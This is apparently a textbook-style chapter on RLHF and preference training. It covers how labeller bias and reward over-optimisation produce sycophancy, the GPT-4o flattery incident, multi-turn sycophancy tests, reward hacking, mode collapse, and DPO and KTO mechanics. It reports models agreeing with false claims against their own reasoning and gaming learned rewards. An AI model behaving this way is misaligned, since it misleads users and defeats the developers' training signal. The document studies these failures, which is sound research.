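| 2 | 1.35 | 1.65 | 45% |
| 1 | 2.91 | 2.72 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 41.2 | 7.4 | 85% |

Light optimisation makes this model slightly less sycophantic, but heavy optimisation makes it much more sycophantic. A developer who compared only the average scores would expect an improvement in all three cases. This is an example of the general problem of over-optimising an imperfect score.

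Shapira and colleagues then trace the reward gap back to the labellers. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting response, they take the log-odds that a labeller prefers the agreeing one, then average this over all such pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly and data is unlimited, this average equals the mean reward of the agreeing responses minus that of the correcting ones. If the model holds only approximately, the agreeing responses are guaranteed a higher mean reward only when the labellers' bias is larger than the model's error.

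The kind of answer that labellers choose more often can still have the lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten answers that agree with the user each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Labellers choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds of agreement winning are −0.09, so agreeing answers have a lower average reward than corrections.

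Labellers might favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes contribute to this bias, it should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjectured this but did not test it.

They did test the rest of the mechanism. For each of a set of factual questions to which a user had added a wrong suggestion or a challenge, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. They scored the answers with three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and larger reward models did no better. Then they had an SFT model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers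 increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and reduced it on the others. The SFT model also became more sycophantic after further training with PPO.

The first result may overstate the bias. The researchers used different instructions to produce the two groups of answers and did not control for length or tone, so the agreeing answers may also have sounded warmer or more confident. The second result is partly a product of the method, since the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers, although a different language model wrote the answers used for sorting. Still, the experiments help explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects from optimisation. Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed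 too.

The correction that Shapira and colleagues propose subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever a response agrees with a false claim. With β as the strength of the KL penalty, the smallest sufficient amount is

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the last row of the table, λ is 0.5 × log(41.2/7.4), or about 0.86, and subtracting it lowers agreement with the false claim from 85% to the original 50%. They prove that, of all the policies that agree with the false claim no more often than the reference model, the penalised policy is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF policy. The penalty does not remove sycophancy that the reference model already had.

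Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a similar signal reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several answers. To apply the penalty, a developer must know which prompts contain false claims and reliably detect agreement, even when it is only implied. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

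### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI's GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the user ratings probably added to the resulting sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused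 too much on short-term feedback.

People normally rate answers to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect the strongest bias in that situation. But the OpenAI case is not a clean test of their theory, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not say how it turned the ratings into a reward. OpenAI also called its explanation an early assessment.

The tests before release had a similar weakness to the training, because they relied partly on user approval, which is a poor check on a model trained partly to win it. The small group of users who tried the update liked it, and automated evaluations of its behaviour looked good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. The company released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.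 It has since promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release even when users' ratings are good.

OpenAI's written principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, so a principle is not enough if training rewards something else. One way to enforce principles is to have an AI judge score answers against them instead of human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that this can also reward agreement. Without mentioning sycophancy, they asked Claude Opus to write scoring rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rubric for social harmony gave higher scores to answers that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user was factually wrong.

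The researchers then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against rubrics for 20 such values, and against rubrics for the opposites. After 1,000 steps, models trained on the first set agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The effect is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. Twenty randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Written principles can therefore reduce or increase sycophancy, depending on what they lead the judge to reward.

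### Sycophancy in 2026 models

Recent models still give in to users, though companies disclose too little about training to show how much of this comes from human comparisons. The measured rate depends heavily on the test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI gave in at or near 0% of the time on short probes, such as questions with a false premise, and concludes that these probes are now too easy to distinguish between models.

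Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, kept up the pressure for longer. Another language model played a user who was mistaken and would not be persuaded, and it adapted each new argument to the last reply, for up to 25 turns. The test used 100 questions that assumed a false fact and 100 requests for advice that assumed a stereotype. The table shows how often each model had endorsed the false assumption outright by the fifth and the last turn:

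| Model | False fact, 5 turns | False fact, 25 turns | Stereotype, 5 turns | Stereotype, 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The false-fact figures include the 2% to 8% of questions on which a model failed to give the correct position in its first answer. Claude Sonnet 5 also served as the judge, which may have affected its own result, though a human annotator agreed with 88% of the judgements in a sample of 100. Few real users would argue the same point for 25 turns, so these rates describe behaviour under stress rather than in ordinary use.

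In the models whose written reasoning was accessible, Tang and colleagues found the correct position still present in 50% to 89% of the reasoning they analysed from turns where the model gave in. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, eventually agreed that traffic lights use weight sensors in the road. In its reasoning, the model had called this a lie and planned a corrective note, but it left the note out of its answer. Ignorance therefore does not explain most of these failures, and more factual training would be unlikely to fix this kind.

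Developers might handle opposite preferences by adapting a model to each user or, as Ouyang and colleagues suggested, by training models that could represent different groups. But adapting a model to its user risks making it more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before a question designed to invite agreement. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model, by an average of seven percentage points, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The profiles and questions were synthetic, so the increase in everyday use could be smaller or larger.

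Sycophancy shows little sign of steady change over time in either direction. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) scored Gemini models from 1 to 5 for sycophancy on 350 adversarial prompts. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.43 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview scored 1.42, although the generation between them was clearly worse. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested 102 models from 17 companies on 60 standard requests for advice and found no upward trend.

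Conlon and Schwardmann also tested how sycophantic advice affects people. In an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision, their chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the option a participant already favoured than against it. The advice still brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, apparently because it contained useful information. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, this effect weakened, and participants found the advice less useful and less enjoyable. Their reaction differs from that in the GPT-4o case, where users who tried the more sycophantic model liked it. Approval may rise with flattery only up to a point, and a company that relies on approval ratings would not know that point in advance.

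## The costs and failures of optimising a learned reward

RLHF can make a model worse even if its labellers never make a mistake. A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it scores some answers too highly. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. A policy trained against such a model can raise its score by apologising more. This is over-optimisation, in which the learned score keeps rising while the true quality of the answers levels off and then falls.

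### When the score rises and quality falls

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a very large number of human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of people. They used InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels, optimised a policy against each one, and measured how the gold score changed. Because the gold model's labels are correct by definition, any fall in the gold score must come from the smaller model's errors.

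They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, without a KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n, in which the policy writes n answers and the small reward model picks one. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain in gold score closely followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = e^(a/b − 1) for PPO. If the curves still held at larger distances, best-of-n would lose its entire gain at twice its peak distance, and PPO would lose its entire gain at about 2.7 times its peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data with n up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they raised n to 60,000.

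One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model picked "A sponge" from ten answers, a tornado from 100, and a pothole from 30,000. It scored the tornado 0.90 and the sponge 0.23, while the gold model scored them −0.34 and 0.48. The gold model scored the pothole 0.55, higher than the sponge. Most people would probably still prefer the sponge, so the gold model is an imperfect substitute for them.

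Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to the policy producing answers unlike those the reward model trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn to favour length, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after this stops helping. They had seen this happen in other experiments with InstructGPT's set-up. Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of any increase in the score is a real improvement, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls.

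Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models did little better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons did not improve the gold score, but four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve but did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. Ending training sooner would have had the same effect. They warn that this result may depend heavily on PPO's settings.

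### More comparisons, better judges and repeated rounds

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one by treating optimisation as a search for the best of many answers. They assume that the answers' true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The best of n such answers is then about σ√(2 log n) better than the average one. A policy with a KL divergence of K can do roughly as well as picking the best of $e^K$ answers. But M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, so they can't identify anything better than the best of those. The lower of the two limits applies:

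$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2M)\}}$$

The second limit is even lower if only some of the compared answers suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation can't add any quality that the comparisons support and may do harm.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter gold model label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on them. The peak gain closely followed √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 600 to 6,000 comparisons adds more than going from 30,000 to 300,000. The pattern held even when noise reversed about a third of the labels. They used best-of-n and a reweighting of fixed sets of answers, and their labels came from a model, so they have yet to confirm the rule for policies trained with reinforcement learning or for human preferences.

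A more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used language models as judges that read two stories and wrote which was better. Policies were trained with an online form of DPO, in which the judge compares pairs of stories the policy has just written, and a larger judge trained on Reddit votes measured their quality. Judges that reasoned before deciding were more accurate on a fixed set of stories, but in seven of eight settings, policies trained by judges that answered immediately reached a higher peak quality. One reasoning judge trained a better policy when it was 79.2% accurate than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

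Quality also fell after its peak, by an average of 60 Elo points with the direct judges and 130 with the reasoning judges. The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as answer format, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. When Raychev and colleagues asked another model to compare the best stories from two of the settings, it preferred those from the direct judges in only 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm their advantage. The results do show that accuracy on a fixed test is not enough to choose a judge by.

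Weakening the penalty for moving away from the reference model also raised quality over the range tested. The highest rating was under 400 with the penalty's weight, β, at 0.1 and about 1,120 with β at 0.002. A strong penalty may prevent over-optimisation only by stopping the policy well before it reaches its best performance.

If the reward model errs because the answers are unfamiliar, developers can collect new comparisons of the policy's current answers and train a new reward model. Gao and colleagues' PPO curve implies that covering the same distance in k rounds adds $b\,d \log k$ to the final gold score, assuming that a and b stay the same in every round. The second round would add 0.69bd, the third 0.41bd and the fourth 0.29bd. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) likewise found, in simulations with a gold model, that over-optimisation decreased from round to round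 but the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Starting each round from the original policy was the most robust approach, though it left less freedom to optimise.

Collecting new comparisons costs money. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents a method that makes the reward model more accurate on the current policy's answers without collecting new data. Policies trained with this method reached a higher final reward than those trained with ordinary PPO, which stopped improving early.

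Replacing PPO does not prevent over-optimisation. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, it also occurs with DPO and when a reward model only selects among finished answers. It can begin before training has completed one pass through the data.

### Why answers become more alike

Even a reward model that captured human preferences perfectly would leave a problem with variety. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that without a KL penalty the best policy gives only the top-scoring response, and that nobody would want a language model to produce only one text.

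A weak penalty has nearly the same effect. In the three-answer example, the optimal policy gave A 44%, B 40% and C 15% with β at 1. With β at 0.1, the weights are 0.2 × e¹⁰, 0.3 × e⁵ and 0.5 × e⁻¹⁰, which give A about 99%, B about 1% and C almost nothing. This nearly eliminates the harmful answer, C, but also B, which was acceptable and began as more likely than A.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress that this is the correct solution to the objective, so a better optimiser would not prevent it. The formula also keeps the reference model's preference between answers with the same reward. If B scored 1 as well, A and B would stay in their original ratio of two to three at every value of β. A good answer that was rare at the start would therefore remain rare relative to a common one with the same score.

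Their remedy raises the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives. Suppose a developer counts both A and B as good. With β at 0.1, the two become equally likely if B's reward is 0.5 and A's is 0.5 + 0.1 × log(0.3/0.2), or about 0.54. GX-Chen and colleagues report more varied output with no loss of quality. But the method needs a threshold for what counts as good, and the policy no longer favours the better answers among those above it.

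Human preferences may narrow the output further. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that annotators tend to favour familiar, predictable text. They model the reward as true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of the response's probability under the reference model. Substituting this into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

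If α is positive, the exponent on the reference probability is greater than one, so common answers become more likely and rare ones less likely. Suppose two jokes are equally useful and have reference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Without the bias, they keep those probabilities. With α and β both at 0.1, the exponent is 2 and the first joke's probability rises to 0.69. If β falls to 0.02, the value InstructGPT used, the exponent is 6 and the probability rises to 0.92.

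Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The two responses in each pair had the same correctness rating, but people still tended to rate the more probable one as more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 when Llama 3.1 supplied the probabilities and 0.65 when GLM 4.5 did. This is good evidence that people prefer typical text, but it doesn't show that the preference is always a mistake, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity and the more typical one may be easier to read.

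The lost variety may be partly recoverable. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking a model for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes instead of one. In creative writing, this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from an ordinary request, which suggests that the models could still produce many answers they rarely gave.

Reinforcement learning is not the only stage that reduces variety, and in some models it isn't the main one. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, at each stage of training for the open Olmo 3 models. The table shows changes as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks:

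| Olmo 3 version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |

The Think model's demonstrations came from only two teacher models, which probably explains its large loss of diversity during SFT. The reinforcement learning here used automatic checks and no KL penalty, so these figures do not measure the effect of RLHF. Models that went from pretraining directly to this kind of reinforcement learning kept 93% of their diversity, but their stories were no better than the pretrained model's.

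Some of the lost variety was worth losing because it came from wrong answers, which also differ from one another. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct answers, 38% of the drop remained on one set of coding problems and 83% on a test of following precise instructions. Removing wrong answers can't explain the loss of variety in creative writing. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of the policy began with the same line.

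The formula also implies that a stronger KL penalty should preserve variety, but Kirk and colleagues did not find this. However, the formula describes the optimal policy, and a partly trained policy may behave differently.

### The alignment tax

InstructGPT's training also weakened abilities that its labellers had not been judging. The model trained with PPO alone did worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage (HellaSwag), and translating French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax, and they worried that a high tax would encourage people to use more capable but less aligned models.

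Mixing next-token prediction on pretraining text into the PPO updates reduced the performance losses on every dataset and raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. The model still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, translation and SQuAD 2.0. The change had little effect on how often labellers preferred the model's answers.

Increasing the KL penalty worked less well. It significantly lowered the reward on held-out prompts, and scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered. Using GPT-3 instead of the SFT model as the reference gave similar results. The penalty compares the two models only on their responses to customer prompts, which cover a much narrower range of language than pretraining text. This may be why it did not protect other abilities.

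Because Ouyang and colleagues measured the alignment tax against GPT-3, some of it may come from SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues later found that reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better than SFT, which makes this more plausible, although they did not train on human preferences.

### Computing cost and instability

SFT keeps one network in memory, while PPO as used in RLHF normally needs four: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value network. For the largest InstructGPT, the policy and reference model had 175 billion parameters each and the other two had six billion each, making 362 billion. The policy and value network need extra memory because they are being trained. The policy also has to generate answers token by token before each round of updates, whereas SFT trains on answers that already exist.

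For the largest InstructGPT model, RLHF took about twelve times as much compute as SFT, but far less than GPT-3's pretraining. The RLHF figure includes the updates on pretraining text that reduced the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training a larger model. This result favours RLHF over more pretraining, but not over a method that learns from the same human comparisons with less compute.

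The twelvefold figure is for single training runs, and a developer may need several runs to find settings that work. Besides the usual learning rate and batch size, InstructGPT's final stage needed values for the KL penalty, the weight on pretraining text, the clipping range and the number of updates per batch. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists unstable optimisation among the central concerns of RLHF, along with changes in the policy's output and exploitation of the reward. Because PPO trains the policy on its own answers, a bad update changes the next batch of training data, which does not happen with SFT's fixed demonstrations.

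It is harder to tell how much PPO's settings matter, because Gao and colleagues mostly used the defaults and acknowledge that other values might produce different trends. They also noticed that PPO's own limits on each update seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but could not explain why.

### Requests that training did not cover

PPO improves a policy's answers to the prompts that developers supply, but whether it improves answers to other requests depends on how well the training generalises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories, including that a sock might help the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this happened because the training set contained too few questions with false premises. The model also did worse when a request combined several conditions, such as listing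 ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

The gap can be wider when the form of the task changes as well as its subject. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that after safety training on chat prompts, a model still misbehaved in agentic tasks, in which it uses software tools to carry out a series of actions. Good behaviour in conversation is therefore weak evidence of how a model will act with tools, unless the training and tests include agentic tasks.

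## Training directly on preferred and rejected answers

PPO takes a lot of compute because it generates and scores new answers during training. A developer who already has answers marked as better or worse can skip this step by including the worse answers directly in the policy's loss. Training is then nearly as simple as SFT, but there is no reward model to score answers that labellers never saw.

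### Unlikelihood training

One early method of this kind dealt with repetition, not human preferences. Language models trained only to predict the next token tend to repeat themselves when they always choose the likeliest one. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, found that 44% of the four-word sequences in such a model's continuations were duplicates, compared with 0.6% in human text. They added a penalty for a set $C_t$ of tokens that the model should avoid at position $t$:

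$$L_t = -\log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\big(1 - \pi(c \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary SFT loss. The second is zero when the unwanted tokens have zero probability and grows without limit as the probability of any one of them approaches 1. Neither of the two versions needed human labels. In one, the unwanted tokens were the words that had already appeared in the passage, except the correct next word. In the other, the model wrote its own continuation and was penalized for words in repeated phrases.

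Using both versions cut the duplicates from 44% to 5.8%, and the second version took only 1,500 updates. The model still predicted the next word of human text correctly 39.5% of the time. Crowdworkers found its continuations more natural than the ordinary model's in 82% of comparisons.

The penalty lowers an unwanted token's logit in proportion to the token's probability, so it weakens as the token becomes less likely. It pushes down a token with probability 0.5 fifty times as hard as one with probability 0.01. But the developer has to know which tokens are bad. This is easy for repetition and hard for a false or harmful answer, because most of its words may be unobjectionable.

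### Deriving DPO

DPO learns from comparisons of whole answers. Rafailov and colleagues start from the policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty, which multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by the total, $Z$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the three-answer example with β at 1, the optimal policy raised A's probability from 0.20 to 0.44. The logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old is 0.80, and adding log Z, which is 0.20, gives A's original score of 1. For C, the log ratio is −1.20, and adding 0.20 gives its original score of −1.

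Nobody can compute $Z$ for a real model, but it is the same for all answers to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores. When Rafailov and colleagues put this expression for the reward into the reward model's loss, the two copies of $\beta \log Z$ cancel:

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

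As before, $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The policy now serves as its own reward model, with β times the log ratio as the implicit reward for an answer. Training needs only a fixed set of comparisons and two networks, the policy and the reference model, whereas PPO needs four networks.

### What one step does

Write $\hat r$ for the implicit reward. Gradient descent on this loss moves the parameters in the direction

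$$\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(y_l) - \hat r(y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

The first term in the brackets is an SFT step on the preferred answer, and the second is an SFT step in reverse on the rejected one. The factor in front scales both equally. It is β times the probability that the policy's implicit rewards assign to the wrong ordering. That probability starts at 0.5, when the policy and reference model are identical. It falls to 0.12 once the preferred answer's implicit reward is 2 higher than the rejected answer's, and would rise to 0.88 if it were 2 lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting.

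Suppose a labeller prefers A to C and β is 1. An SFT step on A would change the logits of A, B and C by +0.8, −0.3 and −0.5, and a reversed step on C would change them by +0.2, +0.3 and −0.5. The two changes to B cancel. After multiplying by the weight of 0.5, A's logit rises by 0.5 and C's falls by 0.5. The table compares this with an SFT step on A, alone and with an unlikelihood penalty on C (α = 1):

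| Answer | Before | SFT on A | SFT on A, penalty on C | DPO, A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (good) | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| B (acceptable) | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| C (harmful) | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.33 |

Unlike SFT, DPO leaves B's logit alone, and B's probability rises slightly because A and C together now take up less room.

DPO's loss does not depend on the probability of B, which is also a weakness. Scores of 1 and −1 imply that labellers choose A over C 88% of the time, and the loss is then lowest when A is 2.96 times as likely as C. The RLHF optimum, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.44, 0.40 and 0.15, meets that condition, but so does a policy that gives B 90% of the time and splits the rest between A and C in the same ratio. Both policies would have the same loss even if B were harmful too.

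### Why the preferred answer can become less likely

In this example, each answer has its own logit, so A's probability can only rise. A real network computes its logits from shared parameters, so training can lower the probabilities of both answers, as long as the rejected one falls further. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

They demonstrated this by training models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" lowered the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the lost probability went mostly to other spellings of "Yes".

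This happens because of how the network computes logits. It represents the text so far as a vector (a list of numbers) and has another vector for each word in its vocabulary. A word's logit is the dot product of its vector and the text's. A DPO step moves the text's vector in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. If the two words are similar, the subtraction removes most of what their vectors have in common, and the remainder may point towards a word with the opposite meaning.

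Suppose each word vector is a single number: 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never". Preferring "No" to "Never" gives a direction of −1 − (−2) = 1, towards "Yes". If the three words start with probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, one DPO step of size 1 changes them to 0.43, 0.47 and 0.10. The loss has fallen because "No" is now five times as likely as "Never", up from three times. But the probability of "No" has also fallen, while that of "Yes" has more than doubled.

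Razin and colleagues found the same problem in safety training. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer each of a set of unsafe requests twice, and ranked refusals above answers that complied. The model already refused most of the requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. After DPO, its refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, although it was being trained to refuse. Gemma-2B-IT's rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and rates on held-out requests dropped by similar amounts.

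Displacement is often harmless, and DPO has made many models better at following general instructions. Displacement does harm when the answers that gain probability are worse than the preferred one. The loss and the accuracy on comparisons would not show this harm, because both depend only on the gap between the preferred and rejected answers.

### Pushing down an unlikely answer

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a second mechanism, the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of one answer, the softmax raises the logit of each other answer in proportion to its current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most.

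If a model gives four answers probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01, a reversed SFT step of size 1 on the last one changes them to about 0.80, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.002. The rejected answer had only one percentage point to lose, so most of the top answer's ten-point gain comes from the two answers that nobody had rejected. An unlikelihood penalty would have changed almost nothing here, because it shrinks as the rejected answer becomes less likely. DPO's weight depends on how the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers have changed relative to the reference model, so it can still strongly penalize an answer that the model would hardly ever give.

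In the three-answer example, the step on the preferred answer cancelled this effect. This can happen only where the two answers are alternatives for the same position in the text. After two answers diverge, their tokens follow different words, so nothing directly offsets the downward push on the rejected tokens.

Ren and Sutherland looked for the effect in Pythia and Qwen models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, each trained on 5,000 comparisons. During DPO, almost every kind of answer they tracked became less likely, including the preferred answers and rephrased versions of them. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred answers. The average log-probability of these tokens, summed over an answer, rose from −113 to −63 in eight passes through the data, which is faster than the rise SFT produces for its demonstrations.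 The most likely tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that concentrating probability on them may explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

### Remedies

The two mechanisms call for different remedies. Displacement comes from pairs that are too similar, so Razin and colleagues removed those pairs. They scored each pair's similarity using the model's internal vectors for the two answers, and found that the higher the score, the more the preferred answer's probability fell during training. The number of words that differed between the answers did not predict this drop. Training on only the 5% of safety pairs with the lowest scores, adjusted for length, raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results.

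Adding an SFT term on the preferred answer also prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering raised refusals further. Human-labelled answers from a varied set of models worked without filtering, presumably because the good and bad answers differed more clearly. For a developer collecting negative examples, a refusal paired with a harmful answer is more useful than two refusals ranked by style.

Squeezing is worst when the rejected answer is unlikely. As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland ran SFT on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before DPO. This makes the rejected answers likely enough for DPO to lower their probability without squeezing the others. Before DPO, the resulting model was slightly worse than one trained only on preferred answers, winning 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The advantage was smaller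 after six passes. The remedy is risky when the rejected answers are harmful, because it first trains the model to produce them.

A less risky option is to train on-policy, with pairs that the current model has just written, so that the rejected answers are ones it is fairly likely to give. Displacement can still occur, as it did for Razin and colleagues, whose refusals came from the models they were training, though they collected them only once, before training began. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt. It derives a score for finding harmful tokens before an update.

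### KTO: single answers marked good or bad

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, remove the need for pairs. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation takes its name from the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. Each training example is one answer with a label, good or bad. If $r$ is the logarithm of the answer's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model, its value is

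$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if the answer is bad} \end{cases}$$

and training maximises the average value. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ control how much good and bad examples count. The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate cheaply by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts. A change that moves the policy a long way just to make one good answer likelier also raises $z_0$, so it gains little.

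With β and both weights at 1, a good label on A and a bad label on C together change the logits by exactly half as much as the DPO step did. The bad label alone lowers C's probability from 0.50 to 0.45 and raises B's more than A's.

Labels can record that two answers are both bad, which is missing when a labeller only ranks harmful answer C above the worse answer D. Suppose the model gives each of these answers 45% of the time and refuses the other 10%. One DPO step on that comparison raises the probability of C to 67% and lowers the probability of refusal to 9%. If the labeller instead marks both answers as bad, one KTO step makes both slightly less likely and raises the probability of refusal to 11%, a small improvement.

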